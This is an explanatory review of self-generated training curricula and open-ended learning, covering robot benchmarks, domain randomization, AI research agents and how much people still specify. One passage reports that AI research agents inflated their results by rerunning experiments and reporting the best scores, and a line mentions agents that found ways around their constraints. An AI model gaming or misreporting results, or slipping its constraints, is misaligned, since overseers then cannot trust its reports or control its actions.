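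Without a rerun like the one Rutherford and colleagues use, chance makes the worst cases look worse than they are. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on every level and tries each one four times, about 6 percent of the levels will show no successes and 25 percent will show one. The worst quarter then appears to have a success rate of 19 percent, although all the levels are equally hard. Gilewicz and colleagues also rank and score the levels on separate attempts, and in a simulation of this situation their estimate was 49 percent.

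### The benchmark on four-legged robots

The five robots are Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, and Spot. Their controllers can't see the ground. A robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and ends at least a metre, scaled to its size, from its starting point. Most robots have six seconds to do this, but Spot, which is slow for its size, has almost sixteen.

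To make a level easier, the program shrinks its features towards flat ground, so a 4-centimetre step becomes a 4-millimetre one at a tenth of full difficulty. The best method solved 43.5 percent of full-difficulty levels on the W01-TEK robot and 19.1 percent on Go1, but no method solved more than 5 percent on the other three robots. The main test therefore uses 2,048 random levels at a quarter of full difficulty. The structured test has seven kinds of terrain, including stairs, slopes, trenches and waves, each at four strengths.

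Three of the fourteen methods draw random levels, at full, easy or mixed difficulty, and one is the hand-designed ladder. Two replay promising levels from the full range, four are versions of ACCEL, and four are versions of PAIRED. The table shows success rates on structured terrain for six of them.

| Robot | Random, full range | Replay, full range | Random, easy | Random, mixed difficulty | ACCEL | Ladder |
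|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| Go1 | 30.2% | 38.3% | 38.6% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 45.8% |
| Go2 | 20.4% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 33.4% | 27.7% |
| Barkour | 22.3% | 37.0% | 28.3% | 34.2% | 38.3% | 42.8% |
| Spot | 9.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 11.8% | 17.1% | 11.9% |

The replay column isolates the effect of choosing levels adaptively, because replay draws new levels from the same range as the first column. ACCEL adds an easy start and level editing to replay.

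The easy start explains the gain on random terrain. Training on easy levels with no adaptive selection matched or beat ACCEL on every robot except Spot. On Go1, it reached 61.6 percent, against 53.7 for ACCEL. Replay improved on full-range random training by 11 points on that robot, and easy levels improved on it by nearly 27.

This test leaves little room for improvement on Go1, however. The robots also receive commands to turn, and a robot that obeys them may end up too close to its starting point to succeed. Even a robot that obeyed every command perfectly would reach the required distance on only about 70 percent of levels. The ladder and the easy levels both came within nine percentage points of that, so the test may not distinguish between good methods.

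Adaptive choice accounts for more of the gain on structured terrain. Gilewicz and colleagues pooled results across robots by rescaling each robot's scores so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averaging the middle half of the runs. Full-range random levels scored 0.33, easy levels 0.57, mixed difficulty 0.75, ACCEL 0.87 and the ladder 0.89. Easy levels therefore provide 0.24 of ACCEL's 0.54 gain over full-range random levels, or about 44 percent. Mixed difficulty, which also ignores the robot's progress, provides 78 percent. Adaptive choice and editing therefore account for between about a fifth and a little more than half of the gain, depending on the baseline. The ladder also adapts, but without a regret estimate or a store of levels.

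These shares are rough because pooling hides large differences between the robots, which is why Gilewicz and colleagues mainly compare methods within each one. The PAIRED variant that was erratic on W01-TEK did best on Spot's structured terrain, with 23.2 percent, and almost never succeeded on Go2. The size of the gain also depends on the range of terrain, which the researchers set to suit W01-TEK. Full-range random training already did fairly well on that robot, but most of the range was too hard for the others, so any method that avoided the harder terrain had an advantage. Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training stopped, so a longer run might change the order.

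Results on the hardest terrain mostly agreed with the averages. On Barkour's random terrain, the ladder averaged 60.1 percent overall and 51.9 percent on the hardest quarter, while full-range random training averaged 20.9 and 13.4 percent. On W01-TEK, full-range training scored about 85 percent both overall and on the hardest quarter, so its remaining failures had little to do with the terrain.

### A generated curriculum that clearly won

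*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. The agent is a fire engine that has to reach the opposite corner of an 8-by-8 grid without entering a burning square. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and a 1-point bonus for visiting water. It loses 1 point for entering fire, which ends the attempt, and receives a small penalty for driving over vegetation.

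An expert designs the hardest grid, and a genetic algorithm creates variants of it, for example by turning burning squares into road. Difficulty is the fraction of routes that fire blocks, counting only routes that go down or right. A 4-by-4 grid has 20 such routes, so if 6 are clear, the difficulty is 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. The algorithm searches for six grids with difficulties spread as evenly as possible. The agent trains on them from easiest to hardest, ending with the expert's original grid, which the researchers also use to test it.

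Liu and David compared this sequence with training only on the target and with 30 random sequences of six grids. The table gives success rates on the target.

| Training steps per grid | Target only | Random sequences | Random sequences, sorted by difficulty | Generated sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 47% | 43% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 63% | 63% | 100% |

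The agent that trained only on the target averaged 0 points. It apparently learned to stay on the road and avoid the fire without reaching the goal, much like the walker that stops in front of a wide gap.

These results are compatible with the robot benchmark because the two make different comparisons. Full-range random terrain includes some manageable levels, whereas an agent trained only on the hardest grid never sees an easy one. The generated sequence also stopped working when Liu and David cut it to its two hardest grids, so the easier grids were essential. Sorting the random sequences by difficulty made almost no difference, which suggests that the choice of grids mattered more than their order. The experiment didn't test random easy variants of the target, so it can't show how much the genetic algorithm adds beyond an easy start.

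The task is also much narrower. The designers knew the target in advance, built the curriculum from it and tested the agent on a grid it had practised. The agent stores its estimates in a table, not a neural network. This setup suits someone with one known problem to solve, but it doesn't test the general skill that the robots needed.

The 100 percent result comes from a single generated sequence, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The other percentages all correspond to whole numbers of agents out of 30, which is consistent with each agent either always succeeding or always failing. If so, Liu and David's 3,000 repeated tests add little information. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, since only 3 of the 30 random sequences worked with the smallest budget. Generating 30 sequences with the algorithm would show whether its success was luck.

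### Scoring a process without a target

An open-ended system has no target to test against, so researchers often judge it by problems it has already solved. Suppose one system solves 50 of the 1,000 courses it tries, and a rival solves 60 different ones. If they test the rival only on the first system's 50, it looks far worse, although it solved more. Enhanced POET's count of solved problems needs no target, but trivial variations can raise the count.

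Researchers don't agree on what they should measure instead. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully agreed on a definition of open-ended evolution, and that MODES, a set of measurements for evolving systems, applies only to some of them. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language models, points out that most definitions require researchers to list in advance the features they will track, but an open-ended system may produce novelty in features that nobody listed. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) suggests that truly open-ended behaviour would move outside any measure fixed beforehand.

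Some projects use a substitute score anyway. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a neural network compares each frame of a simulation with all the earlier ones, and the score is 1 minus the highest similarity. This is easy to compute, but it measures only how visually new a frame is according to that network's comparisons. A level with unfamiliar colours could score well without teaching an agent anything.

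Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object even to the stronger requirement that results be both new and learnable, because an agent can keep producing such results without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among ways of choosing A with expected reward of at least ρ

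Here θ is the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I is the amount of information the action carries about those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in such a way that the average of B over time grows in proportion to elapsed time.

A row of eight slot machines fails this test because identifying the best machine takes at most three bits of information, and after that nothing useful is left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that passes, with an endless row of switches whose values are unknown and average −1. Turning on switches at random loses points on average, but about one in six has a positive value, so an agent can always earn more by learning the values of more switches.

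Under this definition, variations that require no new knowledge add nothing, whereas they would raise a count of solved problems. So far it covers only problems in which the agent's actions don't change the world, which excludes mazes and walkers. It also needs a reward, so someone still has to decide what counts as doing well.

Researchers can compare two open-ended systems by giving both the same budget, selecting solved problems from each by a rule written in advance, and testing each system on the other's problems and on a separate list. *Agentic Artifact Creation* suggests another design, in which systems start with an incomplete brief and evaluators reveal new requirements at set points. This would test how well a system adapts to demands it didn't choose, but it would miss useful discoveries that no evaluator thought to ask for.

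## Moving from simulators to real-world science

Most systems that generate their own problems have run entirely in simulators, which make four things easy that are often hard in a laboratory.

| What the methods need | Example | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | POET rebuilds a course exactly from its seed | Partly available. A fresh sample resembles the last one but is never identical |
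| Cheap trials | AdA trained for 100 billion steps | Rarely available |
| Safe failure | The walker loses 100 points when it falls | Limited. A mistake can ruin equipment or hurt someone |
| A verifier | Python computes the answers in Absolute Zero | Available for some questions. An instrument can measure a reaction's yield, but not whether an explanation of it is right |

Fast, plentiful trials are the hardest feature of simulators to replace. Suppose a laboratory ran POET's loop with physical experiments that take a day each, 100 at a time. POET tries out 512 candidate problems in each round, so one round would take six days. A full run of Enhanced POET had 400 rounds, so screening the candidates alone would take 2,400 days, or more than six years. Training would be slower still. One step of evolution strategies also uses 512 trials, and POET needed an average of 638 steps to solve a course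 of its easiest grade, so solving one such course in the laboratory would take over ten years.

A real laboratory would choose a learner that needs fewer trials. It could also use a model to predict which 100 of the 512 candidates are worth trying, which would cut a round to one day. But such a model is least reliable for experiments unlike any in its training data, which may be the ones worth running.

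### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

Another way to avoid expensive trials is to train in a simulator and use the real world only for testing. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) did this with a five-fingered hand. Its method, *automatic domain randomization*, adjusts the range of simulated worlds as the policy improves.

Training starts in a single simulated world, based on measurements of the real robot. Each property that can vary, such as friction, gravity or the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first. The program then repeats these steps:

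1. It picks a property, sets it to one of its limits, and draws the other properties at random from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy in that world and records how many moves succeed.
3. After enough runs at that limit, it averages the results. If the average is above a high threshold, it widens the range. If the average is below a low threshold, it narrows the range.

In between, the policy trains in simulations whose parameters are sampled from the current ranges. By the end, the simulated cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres in size, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

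The fairest test of the method used a plain block, which the hand had to turn to one requested position after another, up to 50 in a row. Two policies trained for the same time with the same settings, except that people set the ranges for one and the method set them for the other. In simulation, the policy with manual ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 and the automatic one 13.3. Each policy had only ten real trials, but the gap is large, and the simulated scores did not predict it.

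For the Rubik's cube, the hand had to make 43 moves in a fixed order, of which 26 were face turns and 17 were flips of the whole cube. Each row of the table shows the results of ten attempts.

| Training ranges | Sensors for the cube's faces | Average successful moves | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, two weeks | Inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
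| Automatic, months of training | Inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, widest ranges | Inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, widest ranges | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy therefore finished the whole sequence twice. Ordinary software worked out the moves, so the hand had learned to handle the cube but not to solve the puzzle. The last two rows show the same policy, which did half as well when it had to rely on cameras to track the faces. Measuring the outcome takes no effort in a simulator but was a serious problem on the robot.

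Resetting between attempts and failing safely were also difficult. The team started each attempt with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, because a solved cube is easier to set up correctly. They limited motor force to prevent breakage and redesigned parts that kept wearing out. An older block policy originally averaged 18.8 successes but only 4.0 when they retested it, presumably because the hardware and the simulation had changed.

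Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The most useful thing the policy learned may have been how to adapt. It has a memory, and in simulation its later flips of the cube took about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than its first. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. A policy that can adjust to an unfamiliar cube can be trained in a simulator that doesn't match the real cube exactly.

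Later work has continued to widen the range of training worlds automatically. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) maximizes the breadth of the distribution they are drawn from.

All of this depends on people knowing which properties matter. Akkaya and colleagues added random disturbances to cover effects they had not modelled, but they already understood how hands and cubes work. A poorly understood chemical reaction may involve a mechanism that nobody has thought to include in the simulator, and widening the ranges of the known properties won't add it.

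### Research that runs on a computer

Machine learning research is an intermediate case, because its experiments run on computers but can still be slow and expensive. DiscoGen, which Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, generates research tasks for AI agents. A task might require an agent to write a new loss function, the formula that training minimizes. The agent develops its solution on some datasets, and the system tests it on others that the agent has never seen.

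This setup keeps three of the four conveniences. The system restores any files the agent wasn't supposed to change, runs the agent in an isolated container, and verifies its results on the hidden datasets. Trials take more time and compute, because each one involves training a model.

Suppose a research field has m parts of a program that an agent could rewrite, d datasets and b versions of the program. The number of tasks is then

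6 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1).

The 6 comes from three ways of scoring the result and two starting points, an empty file or a working baseline. The next bracket is the number of ways to choose at least one part to rewrite. The last is the number of ways to assign each dataset to development, hidden testing or neither, with at least one dataset in each of the first two groups. For research on environment design, with three parts, four datasets and one version, this gives 6 × 7 × 50 = 2,100 tasks.

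The total over 14 fields is about 99 billion, but 98 percent of it comes from one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, which has 17 datasets. Each extra dataset roughly triples the count without adding a new kind of research question. As with random mazes, the size of the space is a poor measure of its variety.

Goldie and colleagues tested three language models on a fixed set of these tasks. The best produced a working algorithm in 65.7 percent of attempts, and none matched the standard human-designed algorithms overall. When agents had to rewrite every part of the program at once, the best model's success rate fell to 40.5 percent. Difficulty rises fairly smoothly with the number of parts to be rewritten, which would suit a curriculum.

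Goldie and colleagues then had another model revise an agent's instructions 30 times, using feedback from 1, 5, 10 or 30 randomly chosen tasks. With 30 tasks instead of one, the agent's rating on hidden datasets rose from 965 to 1,067 in the fields used for tuning, and from 983 to 1,024 in fields left out of it. The second gain is small, and the two ratings' margins of error overlap. The experiment supports using varied tasks, but it doesn't show that choosing them adaptively helps. They suggest curricula as future work.

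DiscoGen tells the agent which part of a program to improve. The research group Epoch AI ran a more open test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The results were compared with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, or 35 percent by a more generous count. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

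Both models exaggerated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments and reported the best scores, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves. An automatic curriculum that rewarded reported scores would train agents to exaggerate more.

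The test covered a single research problem and did not try any method of generating training tasks. Newer models that apparently remembered the human method did better but still fell short of that method's results, so carrying out a good idea was difficult too. Results like these may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

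Larger computer experiments are also expensive. Sample tasks from OpenRSI, a project that tests AI agents on developing large models, take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100 GPU hours per run. Trying 512 candidates at the lower figure would take 1,000 GPUs about four months.

### The argument for extending the approach

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes *AI-generating algorithms*, which would learn three things that people now design: the structure of the network, the way it learns, and the environments it learns in. Clune calls the idea "a bet on learning in simulated worlds". A long and wasteful search in simulation would produce a general learner that needs few examples, which could then study the real world efficiently. As evidence that this can work, Clune cites evolution, a slow process that produced people, who learn quickly.

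The robot hand and AdA are small examples of such learners, although AdA still failed at skills its training had rarely required. Clune also describes a network that generates training images for recognizing handwritten digits. People could not recognize the images, yet other networks learned from them four times faster than from real digits. This shows that practice problems needn't resemble the real task. But the researchers had tuned the generator by repeatedly testing the networks it trained on the target task, which would be too slow if each test were an experiment that took a day.

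Clune expects that pursuing an ambitious target directly will usually fail. Rewarding engineers for faster ways to heat food would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. He suggests rewarding a new environment when agents trained in earlier environments learn it faster than agents starting from scratch, but still have something to learn. He leaves open how to keep such a generator on problems relevant to our world, but suggests, among other options, restricting it to simulators that follow our laws of physics.

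Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition of the goal. A system produces a series of results, which they call artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions on the expected error:

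- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Someone who has read a laboratory's first 10 papers might predict the findings of the 20th with an error of 3 and those of the 40th with an error of 5. After five more papers, the error for the 20th might fall to 2. If later papers are always harder to predict, and reading more always reduces the error for a given paper, the laboratory is open-ended for that reader. A television showing random noise is not open-ended because the observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't either, because past channels don't help to predict the next one.

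Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA was open-ended by this definition for about a month of training, after which new abilities became rarer. POET stops being open-ended once its agents can solve every terrain it can represent. A language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can learn that dataset. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system must keep testing its ideas against a source of evidence, as scientists do, and they suggest generated tasks and learned world models as ways to provide the experience this requires.

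The definition doesn't require the results to be true, so a series of invented findings that fit together well could be both new and learnable. Ruling them out requires evidence, and gathering evidence is the expensive part of laboratory work.

Some searches may need far fewer trials than POET. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reports that its program ShinkaEvolve solved difficult optimization problems with only 150 trials, which could take as little as two days in the imagined laboratory. But ShinkaEvolve's trials were programs that a computer could run and score.

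### The argument against

A learned simulator can only draw on its training data, and many scientific questions are open because nobody has recorded the answer. Genie 4 renders what its prompt describes, so an agent that practised in its worlds could learn false chemistry. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, the prompt describes a robot arm setting off electric sparks in a laboratory plate.

Simulators built from known laws are useful because they can reveal consequences that nobody expected, such as box riding in hide and seek, but they can't show that one of those laws is wrong. This limitation matters much less in mathematics and software, because a proof or program that passes an exact check in training is just as correct outside it. Generated problems are therefore most likely to help research in those fields first.

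Open-ended research is also hard to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article based on two case studies, points out that agents have made progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify, unlike much of AI research. Sakana AI, despite its optimism, reports self-modified systems that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints. In physical science, a false result could misdirect later experiments for months before anyone repeated the original.

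### What would settle the question

The most direct test of whether the approach works outside simulators would compare a generator, a team of specialists and a random procedure, each choosing the same number of physical experiments in one field. Researchers would define in advance what counts as a finding, and a second laboratory would try to reproduce each one. The approach would pass if the generator's experiments led to more reproduced findings than either of the others.

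Testing Clune's bet would take less laboratory time. Researchers could train several learners, each on a more varied set of simulated problems than the last, and count how many real trials each then needs to reach the same result. The bet looks good if that number keeps falling until it is practical for a laboratory. If it levels off well above that, more simulated variety won't be enough. Simulated scores that rise while real results stay flat would also count against the approach.

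Researchers could already use DiscoGen to compare agents trained on an adaptive curriculum with agents trained on random tasks, giving both groups the same computing budget and testing them in fields neither had practised. Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its own test. If agents trained on generated tasks matched a human invention they had never seen, and people who reran their experiments got the same scores, that would be strong evidence that the training works for research done on computers. It would not show whether the same training helps when each experiment takes a day and uses up the sample.

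## What people still specify

Papers on systems that generate their own training problems tend to emphasise the automatic part. Plappert and colleagues, for example, write that asymmetric self-play discovers goals "without any human priors", but they chose the objects, the rewards for both players, the tolerance for success and the test tasks.

The table compares eight systems by who or what supplies each of six parts. If a cell doesn't name a program or a trained network, the researchers made that choice.

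| System | Problem space | Starting point | Rule for choosing problems | Test of success | Final evaluation | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Five terrain settings with maximum values | Flat ground and an untrained walker | Scores from 50 to 300, then novelty | Reaching the end with 230 points | Courses sampled from those POET solved, and 3,000 random ones | At most 25,200 iterations |
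| PAIRED | A 13-by-13 maze with up to 50 wall blocks | Three untrained networks | A trained adversary, rewarded for regret | Reaching the goal, with more points for speed | Mostly hand-built mazes | Convergence or the end of the budget |
| XLand | Floor tiles, objects and four relations | Untrained agents, with co-players that stand still or move at random | Three tests, with thresholds that a program adjusts | Whether the goal's relations hold | 11,746 generated tasks and 42 hand-written ones | Five generations |
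| Asymmetric self-play (OpenAI) | Objects on a table, within a set area | Random arrangements of the objects | Alice, rewarded when Bob fails | Every object within 4 cm and 0.2 radians | Hand-designed tasks | Five goals per episode, and a chosen length of run |
| Hide and seek | Objects, rules and random layouts | Untrained agents | The opponents, as they learn | Whether a seeker can see a hider | Five hand-designed tasks | After the sixth strategy appeared |
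| OMNI-EPIC | A language model writes programs for a physics engine that people built | Three task descriptions and a trained language model | The language model, told to look for interesting tasks | Code that the language model writes | 50 people checked the success tests, and a language model judged interest | A chosen length of run |
| Absolute Zero | The model writes Python programs, for three types of problem | A trained language model and one trivial program | The proposer, rewarded by a formula for difficulty | Python runs the code | Coding and mathematics benchmarks | A chosen length of run |
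| Genie with SIMA 2 | Genie 3 generates worlds of the kinds the team chose | An agent trained mostly on human play | Gemini in the game ASKA, and a fixed set of training tasks in Genie 3 | Gemini scores a video, and 50 out of 100 is a success | Gemini's scores in scenes the team set aside, and a trial in ASKA with people giving instructions | A chosen number of rounds |

### Parts that programs have taken over

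In all eight systems, a program produces at least some of the individual problems. POET already did this in 2019, and the hide-and-seek system from the same year had no hand-written rule for choosing problems.

Programs have since made more of the choices in systems without opponents. In XLand, the training tasks shifted over the generations towards stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer alternatives. Stooke and colleagues did not set the program to favour any of these, so the shift came from the agents' changing abilities.

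Later systems also automated the design of the problem space and the test of success. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model wrote both the worlds and the code that checks whether the agent succeeded. For SIMA 2, a learned model generated the worlds and another model judged the agent's attempts.

Agents now start with more human material than they used to. POET, PAIRED, XLand, asymmetric self-play and hide and seek all began with untrained networks. The three newest systems in the table, which leave the most to programs, begin with models that learned from human writing or human play. According to the paper on *SIMA 2*, recordings of people make up most of the agent's training data by volume. People also supplied most of the tasks for its first round of reinforcement learning. Google placed them in random game situations and asked them to suggest tasks, then dropped those that a person couldn't finish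 in time.

### POET's reward and its thresholds

In POET, people specify the reward, a choice that is easy to overlook because the formula never changes during the run. Every course rewards forward movement and subtracts 100 points for a fall. POET can make the ground rougher, but it can't create a course that rewards stopping at a marked spot or carrying something.

The thresholds are in the same units as the reward, so changing the reward can change which courses the program admits. Suppose a walker earns 160 points, then stops in front of a gap until time runs out. Its score lies between the thresholds of 50 and 300, so the program admits the course. If every reward were doubled and the thresholds stayed the same, the same walker would score 320, and the program would reject the course as too easy, although the walker never finished it.

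The fall penalty also affects which courses enter training, so a rule meant to measure a course's difficulty partly measures the walker's caution. Two walkers might each earn 140 points before they reach a gap. If one waits there, it scores 140 and the program admits the course. If the other jumps and falls, it scores 40 and the program rejects the same course as too hard.

People set these score thresholds by watching walkers. Wang and colleagues write that a score of 200 generally means the agent can reach the end, and that 230 ensures reasonably efficient walking. They also chose which obstacles a run could use, and for the comparison with hand-built curricula they allowed gaps, stumps and rough ground but not stairs.

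Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that the maximum settings mean the system can eventually "max out" its difficulty, and that the walker's fixed body limits how wide a gap it can jump. They also argue that a truly open-ended process must eventually change the reward function. They suggest encoding the reward along with the course and evolving both, but leave this for future work.

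### Removing a choice or moving it

When a paper reports that a program now makes some choice, people may still be making it in another part of the system. One way to check is to ask what a researcher would edit to get a different result. In POET, someone who wanted harder courses could lower the minimum score of 50 that an agent must reach for the program to admit a new course.

PAIRED does not need a reward threshold like POET's. Dennis and colleagues criticise POET's "manually chosen reward threshold", which makes the program generate and test many courses only to discard them. PAIRED's adversary looks for mazes with the largest gap between two agents' scores. If someone doubled every reward, every gap would double too, and the ranking of the mazes would stay the same. PAIRED therefore removes the need for a person to choose how hard a maze should be.

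In PAIRED, an adversary designs each maze, but people still chose the criteria for tuning the system. Dennis and colleagues searched over the size of the adversary's network, how it places blocks and how many steps the protagonist gets. For one set of experiments they kept the settings that led agents to solve the longest routes, and for the other they chose settings using a separate set of validation mazes.

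In XLand, a program adjusts the thresholds for admitting tasks and keeps the adjustments that produce better agents, so the researchers mostly specify what "better" means instead of the thresholds. Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible, do well on as many as possible, and have broad rather than narrow ability. For the first two generations, the program compared agents by the share of tasks on which they scored at all. Later it switched to the percentile comparison, which gives no credit for excelling at a minority of games. The preference for breadth is reasonable, but the researchers chose it. Someone who wanted specialists would change the measure and still let the program adjust the thresholds.

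When a system uses language models, people often make this choice in a prompt. Gemini scores SIMA 2's attempts using written instructions, which the SIMA Team tuned to match people's preferences. The instructions also reward directness, so an agent that wanders before finding a campfire can score lower than one that walks straight there. Another prompt controls the tasks. In the game ASKA, the team told Gemini to concentrate on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. The team notes that changing this prompt is an easy way to change what the agent practises.

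In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a language model writes the levels, but people again wrote its description of the game and its instructions for altering a level.

A prompt can cover more tasks than a formula for the same effort, because nobody has to write a separate check for each task. But it is harder to see what a prompt specifies. POET's formula shows how much reward an agent loses by falling. In OMNI-EPIC, the tasks that the language model rates as interesting depend on its training text, and a reader can find out which ones they are only by looking at the model's choices.

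Absolute Zero checks answers by running programs, so this step needs no human judgement, although people chose the types of problem.

### Choices that people still make

No system in the table decides when to stop. PAIRED's training repeats until the agent stops improving or "we run out of resources", as Dennis and colleagues put it. The others ran for as long as the researchers thought useful. A program could easily stop a run when a count of new solved problems levels off, but someone would still have to choose what to count and define when it has levelled off.

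People also choose the final evaluation, although programs now do some of the scoring. Stooke and colleagues generated their large test set automatically, but they kept its games simple enough for people to understand quickly and spread them evenly over different degrees of competitiveness. The SIMA Team decided which Genie 3 scenes to keep for testing.

Letting a system write its own evaluation would not obviously be an improvement. Its results would be as hard to judge as POET's were when researchers tested rival methods on courses POET had already solved. It makes sense for people to keep specifying the evaluation even if they automate everything else.

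Researchers set the learner's body, controls, learning algorithm and computing budget in all eight systems, so these aren't in the table. AI systems design learning algorithms in other work, but these eight use ones that people selected.

### How much the remaining choices matter

One view is that the remaining human part is small and will keep shrinking. In 2019, people set POET's difficulty limits by hand. By 2021, XLand's program was adjusting its own, and by 2025 a model could set a task and judge the result. Zhao and colleagues say that Absolute Zero could have started without its single seed program. The announcement of *SIMA 2* describes agents that improve on tasks they had failed without further human demonstrations, and it describes future learning "with minimal human intervention". On this view, someone will eventually automate the prompts too.

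The other view is that a short specification can decide most of what a system becomes. In PAIRED, for example, agents learned to solve only very short mazes when Dennis and colleagues changed just the way the adversary placed objects. Hide and seek produced far fewer strategies when Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team. Describing either change would take only a few lines. In POET, the maximum terrain settings and the walker's body limit every later course, however long the run.

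The systems in the table better support the second view. The first relies on a trend that holds for choosing problems and judging success, but not for the stopping point or the final evaluation, and the starting point contains more human material than it used to. Several of the handovers also moved a choice into a prompt or a measure of fitness. Automating that prompt would require another measure of which prompts are good, and someone would have to supply it.

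The dispute is partly about how much the outcome depends on the specification, which researchers could measure. Several people could independently write instructions for SIMA 2's task-setter, and the team could train one agent with each set. If the agents ended up with similar skills, the instructions would matter little, and the layer that people specify would be thin in the sense relevant to the dispute. If one agent could build a village and another could only explore, the instructions would have determined the result.

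The closest existing evidence comes from hide and seek. When Baker and colleagues added food to the reward, the hiders learned to shut the seekers in instead of building a fort for themselves. This is one comparison in one game, and changing the reward is a bigger change than rewording a prompt.

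## Judging whether choosing problems amounts to setting goals

People can disagree about whether a system sets its own goals because they have different choices in mind. A system that makes its own training problems could choose any of five things.

| Possible choice | Example | Who makes it in PAIRED |
|---|---|---|
| A level | Where the walls of a maze go | The adversary |
| A target state | Which block should end up on top of another | The researchers, since the agent always has to reach the goal square |
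| The test of success | Code that checks whether a robot crossed a bridge | The researchers |
| The generator's own objective | Raising regret, or finding tasks of medium difficulty | The researchers |
| Ends pursued outside training | Running to the corner of any maze, wherever the reward is | Nobody directly, since they result from training |

PAIRED's adversary chooses problems but doesn't set goals. It places the walls, the start and the goal square, but the agent's aim is still to reach that square, wherever it is. The adversary can't reward the agent for avoiding the square or for touching every wall. It also can't change its own objective, which the researchers set. If they reversed its reward, training would push the same network towards mazes that the protagonist handles better than the antagonist. When Dennis and colleagues write of the adversary's "goal", they mean the objective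 they gave it.

Other systems make more of these choices. In asymmetric self-play, an agent called Alice picks target states, and in OMNI-EPIC a language model also writes the test for success. But even SIMA 2's task-setter follows a prompt that people wrote.

### Agents that set their own goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe learners that generate their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them. They call these learners *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". A goal in their sense is a pair

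g = (z, R),

where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm, z might be the target coordinates of a block, and R might return 1 when the block is within 4 centimetres of them and 0 otherwise.

A goal can be distinguished from a *task*, which is a complete learning problem, including the world, the starting state and the reward. Two mazes with different walls are therefore different tasks with the same goal. By this definition, PAIRED's adversary generates tasks but no goals, while Alice in asymmetric self-play generates goals.

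An agent could learn how to describe its goals, which ones are possible, which to try next, and how to measure success. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic if it chooses which goal to try next, even if engineers supply the other three. This is a weak requirement, and whether a system meets it depends on what counts as part of the agent. Their example is Agent57, a game-playing program that picks a number at the start of each training episode to set how much weight exploration gets relative to the game's score. Its developers described this as adjusting the reward from outside. Colas and colleagues point out that if the picking mechanism counts as part of the agent, Agent57 chooses its own goals.

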